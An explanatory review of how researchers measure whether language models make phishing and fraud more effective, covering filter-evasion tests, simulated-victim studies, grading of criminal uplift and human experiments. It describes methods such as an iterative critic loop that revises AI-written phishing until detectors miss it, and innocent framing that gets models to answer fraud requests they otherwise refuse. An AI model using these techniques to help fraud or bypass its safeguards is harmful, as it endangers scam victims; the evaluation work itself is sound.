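# Measuring whether AI helps deceive people, not just automated filters

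## What is being measured: from message to victim

Phishing is fraud in which the sender of a message impersonates someone trustworthy to get the recipient to click, log in, pay or disclose something. Most of it arrives by email, though criminals also use text messages, social media and phone calls. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry consortium, recorded 1,003,924 phishing attacks in the first three months of 2025, according to *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of machine-written phishing.

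Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write such messages fluently and at almost no cost. Whether that makes people easier to deceive is a separate question and harder to measure. Some researchers check whether a message gets past a spam filter. Others send it to volunteers or employees and count clicks, and a few follow real victims until money leaves an account. Any of these results can be called a "success rate", even though they measure different things.

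### The frauds, and what a filter does

*SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 56 papers on machine-written phishing, breaks a phishing message into four parts. The pretext is a false situation or identity ("PayPal has suspended your account"). The inducement tells the reader what to do ("verify it"), and the persuasive cue presses them to do it ("within 30 minutes"). The artefact, usually a link, lets them do it. The story the message tells, such as a password reset or a conference invitation, is called the lure.

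Ordinary phishing sends the same text to many people and profits from volume. Spear phishing targets one person and uses facts about them, such as a current project or a colleague's name. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the security company Barracuda Networks that spear phishing makes up only 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. The estimate deserves some caution because it comes from a vendor.

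In a phone scam, the caller poses as a trusted party, such as the bank's fraud department, and can answer the victim's doubts as they come up. A romance scam is slower, because the fraudster approaches someone on a dating site under a false identity and builds trust before asking for money. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) cites an annual cost of £106 million for romance fraud in the UK.

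A filter, which papers also call a detector or a classifier, is software that labels a message as malicious or harmless. It may consider the wording, the links, the sender's address and the record of the server that sent the message. The mail system then uses the label to refuse the message, move it to a junk folder or deliver it to the inbox. Filters err in both directions, so evaluating one requires both the share of malicious messages it lets through, called the evasion rate, and the share of harmless messages it blocks. The second number is needed because a filter that blocked everything would have an evasion rate of zero. Both numbers can be measured without anyone reading the messages.

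### The chain

Phishing has to get through five steps before anyone loses anything. The message must reach the inbox. The recipient must notice it, believe it, and act on it, say by clicking a link and typing in a password. Then the criminal must turn that action into a loss, for example by logging in and moving money before the bank steps in. The chance that one message gets all the way is a product of conditional probabilities:

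P(loss) = P(delivered) × P(click | delivered) × P(submits | click) × P(loss | submits)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(click | delivered) is the click rate, the share of delivered messages whose link somebody opened. The product is exact as long as each event requires the one before it, which holds here because nobody can click on a message that was never delivered. P(click | delivered) covers both noticing the message and believing it, though some of the believing happens later, on the fake login page, where a curious clicker may still back out. For fraud without a link, the same arithmetic works with other events, such as a reply in place of the click and a bank transfer in place of the password.

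Other researchers divide the chain into different stages. *Cognitive Triaging of Phishing Attacks* (2019) calculates the probability of a click by multiplying three probabilities: that the email reaches the user, that the user fails to detect it, and that an unsuspecting user clicks. This separates believing the email from clicking. In *The Phishing Funnel Model*, Abbasi, Dobolyi and colleagues (2021) start at the fake website and follow the user from visiting it, through browsing and considering it legitimate, to intending a transaction. They tested their model for 12 months on 1,278 employees of two organisations, and it predicted behaviour better than competing models. They conclude that researchers should model the stages together instead of watching for a single action.

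Click rates can differ a good deal depending on whether they include people who never noticed the message. In the simulated campaign of *What You See is Not What You Get* (2023), an email went to 12,639 addresses. After data cleaning, 2,375 users had opened it and 285 had clicked, which is 12% of those who opened it but only about 2% of all addresses. (The cleaning removed people who read their mail in a web browser, so the 2% is somewhat low.) In the campaign in *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018), 92% of 1,350 students opened the email, and 59% of those who opened it, or 55% of all recipients, clicked. The choice of denominator changes the click rate by a factor of about five in the first campaign and very little in the second.

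Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured most of the chain for real spam. They infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its messages to lead to harmless imitations of the criminals' websites. Mail servers accepted an estimated 82.7 million of the 347.6 million messages in a campaign advertising a pharmacy. The imitation pharmacy site logged 10,522 visits and 28 attempted purchases. The researchers could not estimate how many messages had landed in an inbox rather than a junk folder.

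A second Storm campaign was closer to phishing. Its lure was an electronic postcard that supposedly needed special software, and 83.7 million messages produced 3,827 visits and 316 runs of the program, which had been made harmless. Both campaigns got about a quarter of their messages accepted, and their visits per message were of the same order of magnitude, at 0.0030% for the pharmacy campaign and 0.0046% for the postcard campaign. These figures did not predict how differently visitors would act. Only about 0.3% of pharmacy visits led to an attempted purchase, while 8% of postcard visits ended with the program running.

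### Which link each study measures

A filter test measures only part of P(delivered), since messages also fail to arrive for other reasons. Czybik and colleagues ran a phishing experiment on more than 7,700 university employees, and the university exempted their sending server from its spam filter. Only 89.5% of the emails arrived, probably in part because some of the addresses were dead. The experiment measured P(click | delivered), which ranged from 3.7% to 24.2% depending on the type of email. The researchers looked at the filter separately, and it flagged 1 of 3,949 emails.

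*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) measured the same factor on 101 volunteers who did not know the study was about phishing. In other studies, such as *Engineered Persuasion*, participants judged messages they knew were simulated phishing. That study recorded how believable the messages seemed, but no real clicks. Other researchers use a second language model to play the victim, so they can only guess at whether a real person would click or submit information.

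The last two factors, P(submits | click) and P(loss | submits), are the hardest to measure because banks and payment companies hold the evidence. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used data from a large financial services company whose systems could recognise its own customers on phishing pages. At least 7.42% of those customers later suffered a fraudulent transaction. That figure is the product of the two factors, and it doesn't show how many messages the criminals had to send.

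Mai and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute studied the stage before a scam reaches anyone, so their tests involved no victims. They asked fourteen language models for help with romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft, and had an automated grader score how useful the answers would be to a criminal.

The formula does not include the number of messages. The expected number of victims is the number of messages times P(loss), so a criminal who can afford to send a hundred times as many personalised emails gains even if each one is no more convincing than before. Czybik and colleagues put the cost of a machine-personalised email at about $0.03 and the time at 45 seconds, whereas a senior researcher needed 11 hours and 40 minutes to write 100 by hand. Cheaper fraud may well turn out to be the larger danger, but it is not evidence that AI makes any given message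 more deceptive.

### When a proxy misleads

In an invented example, a criminal sends 1,000 phishing messages. The filter lets 40% through, and 10% of the delivered messages get a click, which makes 400 deliveries and 40 clicks. The criminal then has a language model rewrite the text to look less like spam. Delivery rises to 80%, but the blander text is less persuasive and the click rate drops to 4%, which makes 800 deliveries and 32 clicks. The evasion rate has doubled, but the criminal gets a fifth fewer clicks. The rewritten message would have needed a 5% click rate to match the original 40 clicks.

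The order could reverse again further down the chain. If, to continue the invented example, a quarter of the original clickers enter a password and half of the later ones do, the number of stolen passwords rises from 10 to 16.

In general, if rewriting multiplies the four factors by a, b, c and d, it multiplies the chance of a loss by a × b × c × d. For clicks in the example, a is 2 and b is 0.4, so the product is 0.8. A study that reports a alone supports a conclusion about victims if there is reason to think that b × c × d stays near 1, and it is not obvious that there is. Urgent wording may trigger a filter and also hurry a reader into clicking, or it may put the reader off, so b could rise or fall.

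The evasion rate is a proxy measure here, an easily measured substitute for the outcome of interest. Whether a proxy is adequate is a question of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its designers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the idea to psychological testing, where researchers cannot observe traits such as personality directly. The two types of construct validity that matter most for phishing are ecological validity, which is how relevant a test is to real settings, and predictive validity, which is how well its results forecast later performance.

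Whether a measure is valid depends on the question it is used to answer. If a mail administrator is deciding whether to replace her company's filter, the evasion rate on the kind of mail the company receives answers her question almost directly. For someone who wants to know whether AI will raise the number of people who lose money, the same rate is only one of four factors. The disclosed design of *Engineered Persuasion* also suits some questions better than others. Because participants knew what they were looking at, the researchers could show them messages with four levels of workplace detail and ask for their reasons, without sending personalised deception to anyone's real inbox. This is a sensible way to learn which details make a lure believable, but it cannot show how many employees would fall for one on a busy workday, and the paper disclaims any estimate of operational success.

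*Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) checks one such proxy, role-play, against a real phishing test. It tested a security warning on emails in both settings. Among people who opened the email in the real test, 46 of 94 clicked without the warning and 32 of 86 clicked with it. The warning helped in both settings, but the role-play overstated its effect.

Random assignment does not make up for a badly chosen outcome measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls a sound causal estimate on a poor measure "a credible answer to the wrong question".

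### Uplift

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than the same attacker would achieve without it. Only one of those two outcomes ever happens, so researchers need a comparison arm, a group in the experiment whose results they compare with those of the AI group. Even a high click rate for AI-written messages does not show uplift without that comparison.

The choice of comparison can decide the answer. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, 54% of the volunteers who got fully automated AI emails clicked. So did 54% of those who got an email by human experts, and 12% of those who got an ordinary phishing email. Measured against the ordinary email the AI gained 42 percentage points, and measured against the experts it gained nothing. Which of these is the uplift depends on what the attacker would otherwise have sent. (The ordinary email was also much less personal than the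 AI ones, so the 42 points do not isolate the effect of AI authorship.)

Laboratory studies of AI and biological or chemical weapons face the same choice. Their control groups often keep basic internet access, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) notes, because a person without AI can still search the web. The word "uplift" suggests that AI helps. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* prefers "treatment effect", which can be positive, zero or negative. The invented criminal who lost eight clicks by using AI shows why the term should allow for a negative effect.

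| Kind of study | Target | Outcome recorded | Part of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading of model answers (Mai and colleagues) | None | Score for usefulness to a criminal | Before the chain |
| Filter test (Chen and colleagues) | Detection software | Evasion rate | P(delivered), in part |
| Simulated victim | A language model playing a person | The model's response | Stand-in for a click or submission |
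| Disclosed test (*Engineered Persuasion*) | People who know it is a test | Judgements of the message | Stand-in for belief |
| Covert volunteer experiment (Heiding and colleagues) | Volunteers unaware of the purpose | Clicks | P(click \| delivered) |
| Field experiment at work (Czybik and colleagues) | Employees | Clicks; in some studies also submissions and reports | P(click \| delivered), sometimes P(submits \| click) |
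| Study of real crime (Oest and colleagues) | Victims | Fraudulent transactions | P(submits \| click) × P(loss \| submits) |

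## Tests in which the target is a filter

In a filter test, researchers use a language model to write or reword phishing messages, then run them through one or more detectors and count how many get through.

### How the test runs

The phishing messages may come from public archives, or a language model may write them for the study, often addressed to invented people. A sound test includes harmless messages as well. The detector can be a classifier that has learned from thousands of labelled emails, a commercial product, or a general-purpose language model with instructions to judge each message. It usually gives every message a score and flags those above some threshold. The researchers then compare the flags with the true labels and calculate two rates:

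recall = flagged phishing messages / all phishing messages

false positive rate = flagged harmless messages / all harmless messages

The evasion rate is 1 minus recall. Suppose a detector receives 200 phishing emails and 800 harmless ones, and flags 180 of the phishing emails and 8 of the harmless ones. Its recall is 90%, its evasion rate 10% and its false positive rate 1%. If a language model then rewords the phishing emails and the detector flags only 120 of them, recall falls to 60% and the evasion rate rises to 40%. A paper could accurately report that recall fell by a third or that evasion quadrupled.

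Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. Many papers report precision, the share of flagged messages that are phishing, instead of the false positive rate. Precision depends on the proportion of phishing messages in the test. It is 96% in the example, but in an inbox where only 10 emails in 1,000 are phishing, the same detector would flag 9 phishing emails and about 10 harmless ones, so its precision would be below 50%.

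### What the detectors missed

*SpearBot* (Qi, Luo and colleagues, 2024) made evading detection part of the writing process. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 wrote spear-phishing emails to 100 invented students and employees, ten for each person. Three language models acted as critics, and each judged whether the email was phishing and gave reasons. If any critic called it phishing, GPT-4 used the reasons to revise it, for up to ten rounds. Only 11% of the emails satisfied all the critics in the first round. The whole process cost 13 to 15 cents per email.

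The researchers then ran the 1,000 finished emails through nine detectors. Six were trained on public email archives from 1998 to 2022, and the other three were GPT-4 itself with different instructions.

| Detector | Recall on archive emails | Precision on archive emails | Recall on SpearBot emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three conventional classifiers | 95–98% | 95–98% | 10–22% |
| Three small language models trained as classifiers | 99% | 99–100% | 1–3% |
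| GPT-4, shown four labelled emails | 88% | 71% | 45% |
| GPT-4, told to reason step by step | 90% | 84% | 22% |
| GPT-4, with a specialised phishing prompt | 90% | 94% | 21% |

AI authorship was only one of the things that changed when scores fell from 99% to 1%. The archives hold decades-old spam and advance-fee scams, while the published SpearBot examples are polite invitations to webinars and professional groups. Qi and colleagues attribute the small language models' low scores to overfitting, meaning that the detectors had learned the peculiarities of the archives they were trained on.

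The effect of the critics is easier to isolate. GPT-4 with four labelled examples caught 70.3% of the emails written without critics, 59.4% of those written with one critic and 45% of those written with all three. Revision with all three critics lowered this detector's recall by about 25 percentage points. It also had the lowest precision of the detectors on archive emails, so it may have caught more SpearBot emails than the others partly because it flagged more emails of every kind. The SpearBot collection contains no harmless emails, so it can't be used to check this.

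One email that passed every detector invites a software developer to a webinar and displays a link to Google's real developer blog. Nothing in the text distinguishes it from a genuine invitation. It would be phishing if the sender were false and the link led somewhere else, but the detectors had no information about the sender or the link's actual destination.

Chen and colleagues tested more recent material on ten detectors, five from academic research and five from industry, all in the form in which their makers had released them. Their main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes both kinds of error into account:

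MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of phishing messages the detector flagged and missed, and FP and TN are the numbers of harmless messages it flagged and let through. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores about 0. The invented detector above scores 0.91 before the rewording and 0.71 after it.

Nine of the ten detectors scored lower on AI-written collections than on human-written ones. The best, SecureNet, fell from 0.78 to 0.53, while the tenth, a weak detector, rose from 0.22 to 0.27. Chen and colleagues caution that the collections differ in more than authorship, and they added two comparisons that avoid this problem.

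In one comparison, researchers reworded the same 1,600 phishing messages by three different procedures. A detector called ScamLLM scored 0.57 when the rewording mostly swapped in synonyms and 0.01 when a language model rewrote more freely. Between the same two procedures, the score of the open-source filter SpamAssassin rose from 0.23 to 0.42. The other comparison changed only the language model that wrote the messages. SecureNet caught 7.4% of the messages written by DeepSeek, and a detector based on the XGBoost algorithm caught 87.8%. But XGBoost's coefficient on that set was only 0.20, so it probably flagged a lot of harmless mail too.

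The XGBoost detector comes from *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* (Opara, Modesti and Golightly, 2025), where it reached 96% accuracy using stylistic features such as the number of imperative verbs. On messages by the six language models in the benchmark, its coefficient was between 0.15 and 0.23. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) reports that another academic detector, built on the language model T5, identified 98.96% of AI-written phishing in its makers' own study. In the benchmark, that detector scored between −0.15 and 0.41. Claims that a detector catches nearly all AI-written phishing seem as unreliable as claims that such phishing evades nearly every detector.

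Opara and colleagues also tested 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on the filters of three large email providers. Outlook let 96% through and Gmail 86%, while Yahoo blocked 90%, according to Teesside University's summary of the study. But Yahoo also flagged 58–66% of the legitimate AI-written emails, so it only weakly distinguished them from phishing. Outlook let all the legitimate emails through.

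A finding by Chen and colleagues may help explain this. They scored messages for persuasive techniques such as appeals to authority or scarcity. In human-written mail, phishing scored higher than harmless mail on every combination of techniques they report. In AI-written mail the difference largely disappeared, because the harmless messages had become more persuasive too. Yahoo's filter may equally have been responding to the sending account. Because the provider figures cover only AI-written mail, they do not show whether human-written phishing from the same account would have done any worse.

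### Filters and people on the same messages

Some studies have tested the same or closely related messages on both filters and people. In the university experiment by Czybik and colleagues, the commercial filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails. About one recipient in ten clicked on the AI-personalised emails, compared with one in 25 for generic emails and one in four for emails personalised by a researcher. The paper does not break the 3,949 emails down by type, but with only one flagged, the filter can hardly have distinguished between the types, while people's click rates were more than six times higher for researcher-personalised emails than for generic ones.

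The opposite pattern appears in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the volunteer experiment. The researchers asked two language models from 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, to rate how suspicious 381 emails were, and counted a score above 50% as a detection. Newer models have since replaced both.

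The set included the 51 AI-written emails that volunteers had received, and more than half of those volunteers had clicked. Claude flagged all 51, while GPT-4o flagged 15%. The evasion rate was therefore 0% or 85% depending on the detector, although the emails and their effect on people were the same. GPT-4o gave these emails an average suspicion score of 32, compared with 22 for legitimate mail, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms.

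Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, had language models decide whether to follow the links in incoming email. The same model, GPT-4o-mini, let through under 1% of phishing emails when its instructions put security first and 97% when they emphasised efficiency.

Claude detected 353 of the 363 phishing emails (97.25%) in Heiding and colleagues' full set. All ten misses were among the 53 ordinary phishing emails taken from online databases. It caught every spear-phishing email, whether written by AI or a human expert, although the volunteers had been more vulnerable to spear phishing than to ordinary phishing. Whatever made an email suspicious to Claude evidently put people off less. One likely reason is that the researchers asked Claude to look for signs of suspicion, whereas the volunteers were just reading their mail.

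Claude raised no false alarms, but the set contained only 18 legitimate emails, all from the researchers' own inboxes. A detector with a true false positive rate of 15% would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 18. In an inbox with 10 phishing emails per 1,000, that detector would flag nearly 150 harmless messages along with the 10 phishing emails, too many for people to tolerate for long. The set was also 95% phishing and 5% legitimate, roughly the reverse of what most people receive. Heiding and colleagues say that this imbalance limits what they can claim about general email filtering. Their result is good evidence that a language model could recognise these particular spear-phishing emails, but it provides almost no evidence about how much legitimate mail the model would block if deployed as a filter.

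Three graduate students with a background in cybersecurity also reviewed 100 of SpearBot's emails and identified 93%, 89% and 95% as phishing, about twice the share that the best detector caught. Qi and colleagues take this as confirmation that the emails work as phishing, but it also means that trained readers who were looking for phishing found it. Another 20 readers with similar training, who did not know the study's purpose, rated emails from 0 (very dangerous) to 4 (very safe). SpearBot's emails averaged 2.2, close to neutral, while old phishing emails averaged 1.3. This is some evidence that the new emails arouse less suspicion than old ones, but it is not evidence that anyone would click a link in them.

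### From evasion to danger

When detectors miss AI-written phishing, people usually infer that AI makes phishing more dangerous. That inference requires, among other things, that real mail systems also miss these messages.

Detectors in these studies often receive less information than a working filter. Those in *SpearBot* received only the subject and body of each email, and Chen and colleagues say their benchmark covers only text-focused detectors, without the signals available in live systems. According to *Profiler* (2022), a study of phishing detection, Gmail also compares links with a list of sites that Google has already flagged, and Outlook warns users about suspicious sender domains. Fluent prose does not help a bad link or sender get past such checks. Neither company publishes the details of its filter.

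This objection has limits, because the university filter and the three email providers were complete systems, and most of them still let nearly everything through. But small tests may overstate the attacker's success, since a sender who mails 63 messages has little time to earn a bad reputation. Czybik and colleagues note that their sender names would have been a reliable signal for filtering once the campaign's pattern had emerged. Criminals can switch to new domains. Heiding and colleagues budget about one cent per email for this, which is a real expense for someone sending millions of messages but trivial for a targeted attack.

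Public detectors can also be out of date. Researchers can easily download them and run them repeatedly, but a detector trained on mail from 2005 is a poor substitute for a commercial filter that receives constant updates. Eskandarian and colleagues found that AI-written phishing uses vocabulary closer to that of legitimate email than traditional phishing does, and they argue that detectors need both kinds of phishing in their training data. An evasion rate measured against a frozen detector may therefore shrink after the next update, but it is uncertain by how much, because the XGBoost and T5 detectors performed so badly on messages from unfamiliar sources.

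Evading a filter can also change the message itself. In Chen and colleagues' study, the messages that the two best detectors missed after free rewriting were about 15 percentage points less likely to contain explicit urgency than those they caught, and 36 to 38 points less likely to mention a login or an account. Losing such phrases could reduce or increase clicks, and filter tests cannot show which. *SpearBot* reports no click data for its emails either before or after the critics' revisions.

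The ordinary phishing email in the experiment by Heiding and colleagues began as spam from the researchers' own inboxes. Some email programs blocked it for suspicious text, so the researchers toned it down until every program they tried accepted it. It then got the lowest click rate of the four kinds of email. This may be due more to its lack of personal detail than to the toning down, but getting past the filters clearly did not make it persuasive.

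An email that said only "See you at lunch" would pass every filter without deceiving anyone, so passing filters does not show that a message can deceive people. Adding more detectors or messages to the test does not solve this problem. Chen and colleagues similarly complain that most of the studies they reviewed check whether a model's output looks like plausible phishing, while fewer measure clicks, disclosures or payments.

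### Why evasion still matters

The best defense of these tests is that a message must get past the filter before it can deceive anyone, and filters stop a great many harmful messages. Gmail had about 1.8 billion users in 2020, according to *Profiler*, and one change to its filter can protect all of them at once. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) repeats reports that Gmail and Yahoo each block 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware.

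If that figure is roughly right, one malicious message in 1,000 gets through. A technique that reduced blocking from 99.9% to 99% would let through ten in 1,000, a tenfold increase. In the university experiment, AI personalisation multiplied the click rate by less than three. When a filter is already very good, a small loss of recall can therefore help a criminal more than a large gain in persuasion. Targeted mail that already gets through almost every time has little to gain from evading filters better, so further gains have to come from persuasion.

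The 99.9% figure combines phishing with ordinary spam and malware, much of which is presumably crude bulk mail. This would explain how Gmail can have such a high overall rate and still let through 86% of the emails in the test by Opara and colleagues. It also suggests that evasion tests would be most informative on bulk phishing that filters currently stop. Most of the studies here used spear phishing or small batches instead.

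Filter tests are also cheap and harm nobody. Litvak collected 220,000 judgements from 11 models under ten sets of instructions, and Heiding and colleagues estimate that screening 1,000 emails with a language model costs between $3 and $9. Researchers can give a detector three versions of the same 1,600 messages and attribute any difference in its results to the rewording. They cannot test all three versions on the same person, because someone who has just fallen for an email will read the reworded version differently. Each version would need its own group of recipients, and the researchers would have to deceive all of them.

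Filter tests are therefore the right way to find out whether an update has weakened a filter, which writing models or styles a detector misses, and how much harmless mail a company must lose to reach a given recall. The results hold only for mail like that in the test. In Litvak's benchmark, 98.4% of the legitimate emails linked to the sender's own domain, which favoured instructions that told the model to compare the link's domain with the sender's. The same instructions produced far more false alarms on legitimate mail that linked to other domains, such as those of shared documents and meeting tools.

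Filter tests could measure AI's uplift to phishing, but only for delivery. Testers would send human-written and AI-written phishing emails with the same lures and links, from equally trusted accounts, through the same live filters, at the volume a criminal would use. Any difference in the share that reached the inbox would then be due to the text.

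## Tests on simulated victims and on people who know it is a test

A scam victim has to believe a message and act on it, while a filter only has to classify it. To study belief without deceiving anyone, researchers can have a language model play the victim or grade the scammer's material, or they can recruit volunteers who know that the messages belong to a study. Both substitutes are easier to obtain than unsuspecting people but are likely to react differently.

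### Models that play the victim

In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one language model played a scammer and another played an ordinary user. The scams covered ten kinds of fraud, based on case descriptions from China's Ministry of Public Security. Eight models played both roles, against each other and against themselves, in English and Chinese. Each conversation ended when the scam succeeded, the victim recognised it, the exchange broke down or ten turns had passed. Two people checked every outcome against the transcript.

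In 18,648 conversations, the scammer succeeded 4.1% of the time in Chinese and 5.4% in English. The victim identified the scam in 38% of the Chinese conversations and 33% of the English ones, and another 30% and 41% ended without a result. The remaining 28% and 21% broke down, mostly because a model's safety rules stopped it from continuing. Excluding these raises the success rates to 5.7% and 6.8%.

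The success rate of about 1 in 20 does not estimate how often real scams work, as Yuan and colleagues themselves say. Their instructions described the victim as someone in a potentially suspicious situation, which is a hint that real victims don't get. The victim also had nothing to lose. To keep the material harmless, the researchers had the models use bracketed placeholders instead of account numbers and verification codes. Ten turns are also too few for a romance scam, which may take months.

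The transcripts are more useful as a record of tactics. English-language scammers relied on urgency more than Chinese-language ones (78% against 51%). Victims tended to stall when the scammer pressed urgency, and to ask for independent verification when the scammer claimed authority. Someone designing a fraud warning could take ideas from these patterns and then test them on people.

Simulated victims can also be used to optimise deceptive messages. Sato, Ohki and Nishigaki (2025), in *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?*, used one to evolve phishing messages for social media. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote 15 attack strategies and three messages for each. The same model then played the recipient and rated how likely it was to click on the link, from 1 to 10. A strategy's chance of becoming a parent of the next generation was proportional to 1.4 to the power of its average rating,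 so a strategy rated 7.0 was 2.2 times as likely to be chosen as one rated 4.6. The model produced new strategies by combining two parents, or by adapting a single parent to a psychological theory drawn at random from a list of 250.

Over 30 generations, the median strategy's rating rose from about 4.6 to 7.0. An early message that advertised an "AMAZING deal" on Amazon scored 5. A late message that scored 7 praised the recipient's reviews of tech gadgets and promised a product that would make shopping more sustainable. The simulated recipient had no profile, and therefore no reviews, but the model's response treated the praise as true and gave the recipient's expertise as a reason to click. A real person who had never reviewed a gadget would probably have wondered whether the message was meant for someone else.

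This kind of search keeps whatever raises the score, including anything that works only on the model doing the scoring. The rise from 4.6 to 7.0 shows that the search worked, but not that the later messages were more persuasive to people. Having a different model rate the first and last generations would have been an easy partial check. Sato and colleagues call the effect on real people uncertain, and they cite research on both sides of whether language models can predict human responses.

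Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations*, tried to make simulated victims more realistic by including a personality trait, such as agreeableness or conscientiousness, in their instructions. The attacker posed as a recruiter, a journalist or a funding agency and tried to extract personal, financial or patent information. Two people and a language model rated how far each of 900 attacks had succeeded, and they agreed well (a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement). They were rating what happened in the transcripts, so their agreement cannot show that people with those traits would have behaved the same way.

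For that, the researchers compared their results with published psychology. Agreeable victims gave in more often, as the literature would suggest. But a model given a description of an agreeable person may just act it out, and it has probably been trained on some of the same literature. This kind of check can also be weak because the literature can support opposite results. Conscientious victims were more vulnerable to attackers who seemed official, and Kumarage and colleagues cite research on rule-following that fits this, but earlier in the same paper they cite research linking *low* conscientiousness to falling for phishing.

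A stronger check would give the same messages to models and to unsuspecting people and compare the results. The difference could be large. In the study by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed only ordinary phishing emails, the kind that volunteers clicked on least. A simulated victim that behaved like Claude would have ranked the most dangerous emails as the least likely to work. A model told to act as a recipient, and not to look for suspicious signs, might respond more like people do.

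### Grading the help a criminal would get

Mai and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested how much help language models give to someone planning a fraud, without including a victim. With advice from law enforcement, they divided fraud into six stages: planning, gathering information on targets, falsifying identities or documents, engaging the victim, evading detection and scaling up. They wrote an opening question and a follow-up for each stage, making a fixed sequence of 12 prompts.

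They wrote versions of this sequence for three crimes (romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft) and three kinds of criminal (a lone amateur, a lone technical expert and an organised group). Each version had an openly malicious form and a form that gave an innocent reason, such as preparing a security presentation, making 216 prompts in all. They also tried adding simple jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to switch off a model's safeguards. They ran 1,674 sequences on 14 models in various settings, producing 20,088 graded responses.

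GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, gave each response two scores from 1 to 6. The first, actionability, measures whether the response contains material a criminal could use. A refusal scores 1, generic information scores 2, a customised draft that still needs work scores 3, and ready-to-use material scores 4. Scores of 5 and 6 are for tools that carry out tasks themselves. The second score, information access, compares the response with what a criminal could find by searching the web.

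On actionability, 88.5% of responses scored 1 or 2, and 5.6% scored 4 or more. On information access, 67.5% scored 1 or 2. The paper concludes that information from current text models gives "relatively minimal uplift" for fraud unless criminals make extensive efforts to get around the safeguards.

Innocent framing and the choice of model both made a large difference. Innocent framing raised the average actionability score by 0.86 points and the information score by 1.20. Its effect was greatest for identity theft, where models almost always refused openly malicious requests but often answered the same questions when they seemed to come from a security researcher. Two of the 14 models were "uncensored", meaning that somebody had retrained them to remove their safeguards, and 22.5% of their responses scored 4 or more on actionability. The simple jailbreaks had no detectable effect.

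The grader agreed fairly well with human experts. Agreement was measured with α, which is 1 when graders always agree and about 0 when they agree only by chance. For actionability, α was 0.72 between the grader and the experts, compared with 0.85 among the experts themselves. For information access it was 0.79, slightly above the experts' 0.76. The paper's limitations section reverses this, describing agreement as weaker on information access. The web-search standard is less reliable because experts judged from experience what a search would turn up, and nobody ran the searches. The conclusion about uplift therefore does not rest on a comparison with criminals who had only a search engine.

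Even with perfect grading, these scores could not show whether the text would deceive anyone, because neither scale measures how convincing the material is. An opening message for a dating site scores 4 if it is ready to send, regardless of how many recipients would answer it. One uncensored model, asked for realistic backstories for dating profiles, added a reminder to be "authentic and honest" and warned against inventing a persona. The response still scored 4, which was correct under the rubric because the advice did not make the backstories any less usable.

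The scores also combine ability with willingness, because a refusal gets the lowest mark. With innocent framing, the lowest predicted score for actionability was 1.45, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the highest was 3.26, for an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B. Llama is a small, older model that is unlikely to write more persuasively than Claude. It scored higher because it complied. A combined score is the right measure for a company that wants to know whether its safeguards work, but it doesn't isolate how well a model writes, which is what matters to a criminal who has already found a willing one.

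Averaging over the six stages can hide the help that matters most. Suppose a model refused ten of the 12 prompts but wrote excellent, ready-to-send love letters for the two about engaging the victim. Five-sixths of its responses would score 1, yet a romance scammer who already had a fake profile and a list of targets might need nothing else. The finding of minimal uplift therefore does not show how well, if at all, AI-written messages deceive people.

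### The Brigham Young pilot

People are better judges than models of what would convince people, even when they know the messages are not real. In *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, Francia, Taylor and colleagues (2024) asked 25 volunteers to judge text messages written for each of them. The volunteers first filled in a survey about their job, hobbies and something they had recently posted on social media. About a month later, each was interviewed and given 12 messages on printed sheets, six written by GPT-4 and six by students. They ranked the messages from most to least likely to make them click, then marked the point where they would stop clicking.

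While the volunteers sorted the messages, the researchers did not tell them outright that the messages were phishing. But the volunteers had signed up to evaluate messages written from their survey answers, so they knew that none was a real invitation or bank alert.

Volunteers said they would click on 28% of GPT-4's messages (42 of 150) and 21.3% of the students' messages (32 of 150). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.182). The odds of a stated click were 1.43 times as high for GPT-4, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 2.45, so the data are compatible with anything from a modest advantage for the students to a large one for GPT-4. The subject of the message had a clearer effect than its author. Volunteers said they would click on 38% of the messages about their jobs, 19% of those about hobbies and 17% of those based on social media posts.

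The human-written messages in the comparison came from 99 students in a cybersecurity programme and a course on deception, who each had 15 minutes to write up to four. They had practised writing phishing messages in class, and the researchers discarded their weakest attempts, but they were still beginners. GPT-4 worked from the same short prompts. A result in its favour would have shown that it could outdo beginners under time pressure, which is useful evidence about amateur criminals but weak evidence about professionals.

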